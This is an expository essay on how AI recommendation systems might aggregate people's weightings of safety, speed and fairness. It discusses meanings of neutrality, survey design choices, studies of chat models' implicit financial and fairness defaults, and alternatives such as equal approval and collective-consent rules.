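The last row of the hospital's table comes from a limit on harm. The developer maximises total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor, here the welfare they would get from coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor changes nothing for Ana and Ben, because both already gain from the best policy. In the hospital, any gain for one group would push the other below the floor, so the system can do no better than a coin toss. A lower floor would allow some gain for the majority, but somebody has to decide how much loss a minority should bear.

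The researchers tested these methods on people's choices in four domains. The table shows how much less total welfare the random dictatorship produced than the best possible model. It also shows the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a decision, and how often the fitted weightings predicted a person's other answers.

| Domain | Welfare lost | Gap between the sides | Correct predictions |
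|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses are much smaller than in the worst case, and they shrink as people agree more. Among the 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models, some were worse off than if coin tosses had decided. This happened under the random dictatorship, under training on pooled comparisons, and even under the model with the highest total welfare. Welfare floors prevented it but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's wishes conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

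These welfare figures depend on comparing welfare between people, which the data cannot justify. The size of a person's fitted weights depends on how consistently they chose, so a consistent respondent with little at stake can count for more than an inconsistent one with a lot to lose. The Moral Machine result is the least certain of the four. Its respondents appear to disagree the most, but their fitted weights are also the worst at predicting their own answers, so some of that disagreement is probably noise.

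## Could a combined weighting be a neutral default for automated recommendations?

A developer who sells the city's ranking system elsewhere, or builds an assistant that millions of people consult, has to decide how it will weigh safety, speed and fairness for users who have expressed no view. One appealing default is the average of a whole population's weightings, because it seems to take nobody's side. "Neutral" can mean at least four things here, and the average is neutral in only some of those senses.

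### Four meanings of "neutral"

A rule can be neutral by *treating all respondents alike*, so that exchanging two people's answers never changes the result. Averaging does this. Ana's and Ben's weightings average to 0.25 for average benefit, 0.3 for safety, 0.15 for speed and 0.3 for the worst-off, regardless of who gave which answers. But equal treatment doesn't guarantee equal influence. The hospital's averaged weighting counted each member of the 40% minority the same as everyone else, and the minority still lost every decision.

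Neutral can also mean treating all options alike. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* uses a version of this condition, in which society must accept both or neither of two options that every voter values equally. A weighted sum meets this condition because two programmes with the same scores always get the same total. A language model that makes the comparison itself may not meet it. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, six of the seven open models tended to favour whichever came first. A weighting is never neutral between kinds of options, since a high weight on safety is meant to favour safe programmes.

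Neutrality can also mean needing no contested justification. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, discuss the idea that political principles should not depend on ranking one view of the good life above others. They think this may be achievable among people who already accept values such as tolerance. A combined weighting requires much more agreement, because residents would have to accept that one of Ana's points counts as much as one of Ben's, that the mean is the right kind of average, and that fairness should be averaged at all. Farah, who put the worst-off first, could reject all three.

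Finally, a default might be neutral by *having equal effects on rival views*. The averaged weighting selects the lead pipes, which are Ben's first choice but fall 2.1 points short of Ana's. Vaccination, Ana's first choice, would leave Ben 2.5 points short of his. The new treatment comes closest to equal effects, leaving Ana 2.8 points short and Ben 2.3, but both of them think it is worse than the pipes, so equal effects are not always worth having. Fisher and colleagues point out that equal effects are also hard to check, because nobody knows all the consequences in advance. Taking a middle position or doing nothing does not solve the problem, since a middle position is still a position and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

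Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. This idea fits the average, which is largely neutral between respondents, fairly neutral between options, and hardly neutral in its justification and effects.

### Five choices before the first number

Even treating respondents equally means little until someone has decided whom to survey. The survey's designer must also choose what to ask about, which units to use, how to combine the answers and which to leave out. A study of welfare benefits shows how much these choices can matter.

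Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI systems that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more applicants. The first study had 987 American participants, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and a fifth of them were claiming welfare. Participants saw 36 combinations, in which the AI was one to six weeks faster than the usual eight-week wait and made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as someone in the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa.

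The second study repeated this with 1,462 people in Britain but changed the usual wait to four weeks. About half of the participants were claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems. The researchers worked out each trade-off by comparing how strongly speed and accuracy affected people's answers. The last column below converts all three results to the same unit.

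| Study | Usual wait | Accuracy given up for one week | Accuracy given up for a 1% shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, rating scale | 8 weeks | 2.4 points | 0.19 points |
| Britain, rating scale | 4 weeks | 5 points | 0.20 points |
| United States, pairs | 8 weeks | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |

The British seem twice as willing as Americans to accept errors for speed when the time saved is measured in weeks, but the three results are almost identical when it is measured as a share of the usual wait. A developer who wants a default for a benefit that normally takes two weeks has to choose between these units. Saving one week would justify 2.4 more points of false rejections by the American weekly figure, but about 10 by the proportional one.

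Participants in the third study may also have understood the percentages differently. Public servants wrongly rejected 30% of claims, and one AI system had a "10% higher chance of false rejection", which could mean a rate of 33% or 40%.

A combined weighting also depends on what the survey covers. When the British participants considered an AI system that was as fast and accurate as a public servant, their average rating was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. A trade-off between speed and accuracy leaves out this preference for a human, and the third study could not detect it because both options in every pair were AI systems. A department that adopted AI whenever the speed justified the errors would sometimes adopt it where people still wanted a person to decide.

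The effect of excluding answers is harder to see. Few people would object to Dong and colleagues removing British participants who contradicted themselves about whether they claimed Universal Credit. Excluding answers that participants said they would reconsider, as happened with the interviews behind Britain's health values, is more debatable. The rule for combining answers also matters. In the British life-satisfaction experiment, switching from the mean to the median nearly doubled the apparent sacrifice for equality.

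### Claimants and everybody else

Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the first study and 5.7 in the second. Because only a fifth of the American sample were claimants, the people the system will assess, the overall average represents them much less well than it represents non-claimants. It is about 4.7 points from the average for claimants and 1.2 points from the average for non-claimants.

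In the third study, claimants would give up 0.2 points of accuracy for a 1% shorter wait, and non-claimants would give up 0.3. The two groups gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising because claimants are the ones who have to wait.

When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the United States. In Britain they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were 4.8 points too low in the United States but close to correct in Britain. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew current claimants, guessed no more accurately than the rest. A city therefore can't make up for a shortage of claimants in its survey by asking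 other people to answer as claimants would.

These gaps are consistent but small. In the British condition where AI and public servants performed equally, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, and the difference between the groups is about a fifth of that. Giving claimants more weight would move the default slightly but leave most of the disagreement in place. Dong and colleagues still have good reason to worry about the direction of the error, because false rejections harm claimants and hardly anyone else.

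Two meanings of neutrality also conflict in the study. The department could count every respondent equally, which treats respondents alike, or count claimants more because they bear the errors, which might bring the effects on the two groups closer together. It has to choose between these, and it cannot determine from the survey which to prefer.

### How far a default moves people

The choice of default weighting matters because recommendations can influence what users choose. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choice. About 81% revised it, and roughly 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one weighting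 led an assistant to recommend 70% in stocks and another 40%, a similar effect would leave users' stock allocations about 11 percentage points apart.

This is an effect of advice, not of a strict default, because the participants had already made their own choice. The influence is probably greater on people who have not yet thought about the question. When an AI agent acts without asking, its default determines the whole result.

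Publishing the default would not remove its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can sway people's political decisions even when people know the models are biased.

### What chat models recommend now

Chat models already have defaults for risk, delay and fairness, although nobody chose most of them openly. The best evidence on delay comes from Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed a chat model's advice every year for life, and estimated the discount factor and risk aversion that best explained the results in a standard economic model.

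| Model and type of request | Discount factor | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, users' own words | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, users' own words | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, users' own words | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed request by the researchers | 0.990 | 4.7 |

A discount factor above 1 means a benefit counts for more the later it comes. At 1.034, a benefit 30 years away counts 2.7 times as much as the same benefit today, while at 0.990 it counts about three quarters as much. Risk aversion is on the same scale as η in the earlier table. At 5.3, an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000 is worth about the same as a guaranteed £23,500.

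Choukhmane and colleagues consider this level of risk aversion normal but the patience unrealistic. They suggest that the models may recommend saving too much because people usually save less than they are told to. If so, the patience figure reflects a guess about users' behaviour rather than a view about the value of the future. The last row also shows that the implied patience depends on how the request is written, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

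The same study found that GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share in diversified stock funds to men than to women. About two thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different requests. The remaining third appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the same requests.

Users can state their own attitude to risk in place of the default, and models then follow it very closely. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the profiles of 800 real American households. For each household, they varied only the answer to one question about willingness to take financial risks, using the two answers the household had given two years apart. Where those answers differed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.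 In the survey behind the profiles, 41% of households had changed their answer, and much of that change was probably noise.

When the researchers warned the models that such answers are unreliable, the models moved their recommendations for everyone towards a hidden default, a generic middle portfolio that no client had asked for. The recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for the boldest clients.

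Other tests measure the choices models make themselves, which are weaker evidence about the advice they give. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini were far more patient than people on a standard questionnaire about sooner and later payments. By the questionnaire's usual formula, $100 in 100 days was worth about $86 today to the models and $43 to a human comparison group. *Artificial Finance* (2025) also places seven models at the patient end of a ranking with 53 countries. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow any regular pattern of discounting, so a single discount factor may describe them badly.

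How models treat fairness depends heavily on the task. In the medical dilemmas of *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models ranked justice above other principles such as benefiting the patient, and they mostly took justice to mean equal shares rather than priority for those in greatest need. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models allocating resources gave less weight to equality when they had to keep their answers short. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when the model was limited to one sentence. A user who asks for a brief answer may therefore get a different trade-off between total benefit and its distribution.

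*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with 150 people. Each imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items, and judged whether their own share was acceptable or chose whether to swap it. The models were more likely than people to approve of divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share, and their approval dropped more sharply when a division fell short of that standard. Most answers were yes-or-no, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time.

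### The case for publishing a default

The strongest argument for a surveyed default is that it would replace something worse. Any system that ranks options uses some weighting, even if nobody wrote it down, and current weightings can change when a user states their gender or asks for a brief answer. If the city published its weights, Ana could recalculate the ranking, find which weight determined the result and object to it. She could also ask who answered the survey and commission another one. She has no comparable way to challenge a preference that a developer accidentally created during training.

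A developer could also make a system follow the published figures. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched those targets. An auditor could run similar tests to check whether a commercial system still behaves as documented.

Stray (2025) adds in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a widely used system must answer thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody foresaw. Designers cannot work out the right position on each one, so the defaults matter a great deal.

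This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but only part of it supports averaging. If a developer invented weights and published them, Ana could recalculate the ranking just as easily. The survey adds evidence that others can check, and they can repeat the survey themselves. That usefully makes the default easier to contest, but it doesn't by itself make the default neutral.

### Objections to an averaged default

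Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should be trained for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law, rather than to satisfy people's preferences. They argue that these preferences often lead societies into failure, and that training on approval teaches models to flatter. However, they allow a "wide band of legitimate value tradeoffs" within those limits, and the city's choice between safety, speed and fairness appears to be one of them.

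Their objection is more damaging where preferences depend on factual mistakes. Someone who thinks public servants almost never reject a valid claim may refuse an AI system they would accept if they knew the true rate. Averaging such answers builds the mistake into the weighting. The city can reduce this problem by giving people the facts before asking for their preferences, but someone then has to decide which facts to include.

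Another objection is that the average may be nobody's view. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries said an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested (49%), and they disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. People wrote only a few sentences each, so many may care about values they didn't mention.

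The same problem arises with Ana and Ben, whose average weight on safety is 0.3 even though Ana's is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1. The average could still work as a compromise, since people often accept compromises that none of them would have proposed, but the gap is a reason not to describe it as what the public thinks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people distinguish between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A user might accept a default they disagree with if they can easily change it.

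The third worry is that a shared default would make decisions more uniform. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's choices of films, books and podcasts with choices that AI agents made for them, and found that the agents' choices were less distinctive and less varied. The same could happen with public decisions. Suppose 100 cities must choose between vaccination and pipes. Using their own residents' weightings, 52 would choose pipes and 48 would choose vaccination. If they all use one national default that favours pipes, all 100 choose pipes. Residents of 48 cities then get a programme they rank lower, and nobody learns how well vaccination would have worked.

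Uniformity also has advantages, since two patients with identical records should probably get the same treatment from the same health service, whichever hospital they visit. The objection is therefore weaker for decisions where people have a claim to equal treatment than for decisions that communities could reasonably make differently.

### Alternatives to a single default

The table applies the four meanings of neutrality to a combined weighting and five alternatives.

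| Approach | Respondents alike? | Options alike? | No contested justification? | Equal effects on rival views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined weighting | Yes, among those surveyed | Yes | No | No |
| Ask the user | Only the user counts | Yes | Nearly, if only the user is affected | Each user's view governs their own case |
| Show how the ranking changes | Yes, if it includes everyone's weights | Yes | Partly, as someone picks the range | Depends on who then decides |
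| Recommend only what wins at every admissible weight | Yes, if the range includes everyone | Yes | Partly, as someone picks the range | No, silence favours current plans |
| Maximum equal approval | No, it counts sides equally | Yes | No, someone picks the sides | Equal approval, not equal effects |
| Collective consent | Yes | Yes, but the list matters | Partly, as someone sets the threshold | Groups can block in proportion to size |

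*Asking the user* works well when the decision affects only that person. Bakshi and colleagues simulated clients whose answer about risk had moved by one level since their previous answer. Models that gave advice immediately changed the recommended share in stocks by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked whether the change was deliberate, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points if the client said it was a mistake, and at least as far as it did without the question if the client confirmed it. Warning the models about unreliable answers was much less effective, because it roughly halved their response to both mistakes and real changes. The clients' replies were scripted and perfectly clear, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly.

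The city can't solve its problem this way, because the user of its system is an official whose answer would also decide the matter for Ana and Ben. This is one form of the moral proxy problem.

*Showing how the ranking changes* gives residents more useful information than naming only a winner. With the averaged weights, the pipes beat vaccination by 6.45 to 6.25. If the city cut the weight on the worst-off from 0.30 to 0.27 and moved the difference to safety, vaccination would come first. The survey is very unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish those two weightings, so reporting only "pipes" would hide how close the decision was. Someone still has to make the decision after seeing this display, and people with more time or expertise may have more influence over it.

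A stricter approach is to *recommend only what wins at every admissible weight*. If the city admits every mixture of Ana's and Ben's weightings, the pipes always beat the treatment, so the system can advise against the treatment. It can't choose between vaccination and the pipes, because vaccination beats the pipes only when Ana's weighting makes up more than about 54% of the mixture. This approach avoids inventing a precise trade-off where options may be on a par. But the more views the city admits, the less the system can recommend. If the city also admitted the weighting of a resident who cares only about average benefit, the treatment would rank first under that weighting, and the system could no longer rule out any option. And if the city already has a vaccination programme, making no recommendation will probably keep it in place.

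### Equal approval and approximate neutrality

Stray's proposal, *maximum equal approval*, concerns what a system writes about a controversial question. People on each side approve of an answer if it fairly includes their perspective, even if it also includes others. The best answer has the highest approval rate that all sides share. Suppose the city has three draft explanations of its choice. The first draft has approval from 80% of residents who prioritize safety and 30% of those who prioritize the worst-off. The second has 55% approval on both sides and the third has 35% on both, so Stray's rule selects the second.

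The rule gives each side equal weight regardless of size, so a view that a tenth of residents hold has the same protection as one that the rest share. Stray sees this as a strength, but it gives a lot of power to whoever defines the sides. Stray thinks a test may handle only three to five groups, and warns that somebody could manipulate it by making a fringe view look popular. Sides that approve equally may still be affected unequally, and Stray does not want to require equal effects. A model trained never to change anyone's mind might have to hide good arguments.

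The proposal suits explanations better than decisions, because an explanation can include both Ana's and Ben's reasons, but the city can buy only one programme.

Fisher and colleagues' eight ways to approximate political neutrality cover more ground, and each has a counterpart in the city's problem:

- *Refusal*: the system declines to rank the programmes.
- *Avoidance*: it gives related facts, such as current spending, but no ranking.
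- *Reasonable pluralism*: it gives the ranking under each reasonable weighting.
- *Output transparency*: it gives one ranking and states which weighting produced it.
- *Uniform neutrality*: it uses the same weighting for every user.
- *Reflective neutrality*: it uses each user's own weighting.
- *System transparency*: the developer publishes the system's general leanings.
- *Neutrality through diversity*: different systems use different weightings, and users choose among them.

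Refusal treats everyone alike, but it leaves current policy in place, which favors people who like that policy. Avoidance can also favor one side, because users may read a statement of current spending as an endorsement. A combined weighting provides uniform neutrality, while asking the user provides reflective neutrality. No system can fully achieve both when users disagree, so a developer who promises neutrality has to say which kind. The transparency methods are compatible with any weighting, even a very one-sided one, and they help only users who can go elsewhere, which Ana can't do because she cannot choose a different city government for one decision.

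### Asking what people can accept

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* changes the question from which option is best to which options society can accept. Each person reports how much they value every option and which ones they find acceptable. The result can include all, some or none of the options. The paper gives three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it would place a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

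The simplest version accepts every option that at least a fixed share of people, such as 40% or 90%, find acceptable. Another version, the *disapproval veto core*, protects minorities. A group can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer a large enough set of other options to it. That set's share of the full list (including the blocked option) must be greater than 100% minus the group's share of the population.

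Suppose 40% of residents share Ana's ranking and find the treatment unacceptable, while everybody else would accept it. The 40% can block the treatment if they prefer more than 60% of the programmes to it, and they do, because they prefer two of the three, or 67%. A group of 30% with the same ranking would need more than 70%, so it could not block the treatment. Minorities therefore have more protection than under the average, where they may lose every time, but the protection depends on the group's size and on the list of options. If an official lists three nearly identical vaccination programmes instead of one, the group of 30% prefers four of the five options to the treatment, or 80%, and can now block it.

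The method treats respondents alike and doesn't require one of Ana's points to equal one of Ben's. Somebody still has to set the threshold and draw up the list. The method only excludes unacceptable options, so the city would also need another rule to choose among the rest.

The paper's framework also allows for continuous sets of options, so the city could ask residents which weightings they find acceptable instead of which programmes. The weightings selected this way could set the range for a system that recommends an option only if it wins at every weighting in that range. This would give the limits of the range a public basis, which they otherwise lack. But it would require people to judge sets of abstract numbers, and many respondents in the kidney surveys gave different answers about the same two patients from one day to the next.
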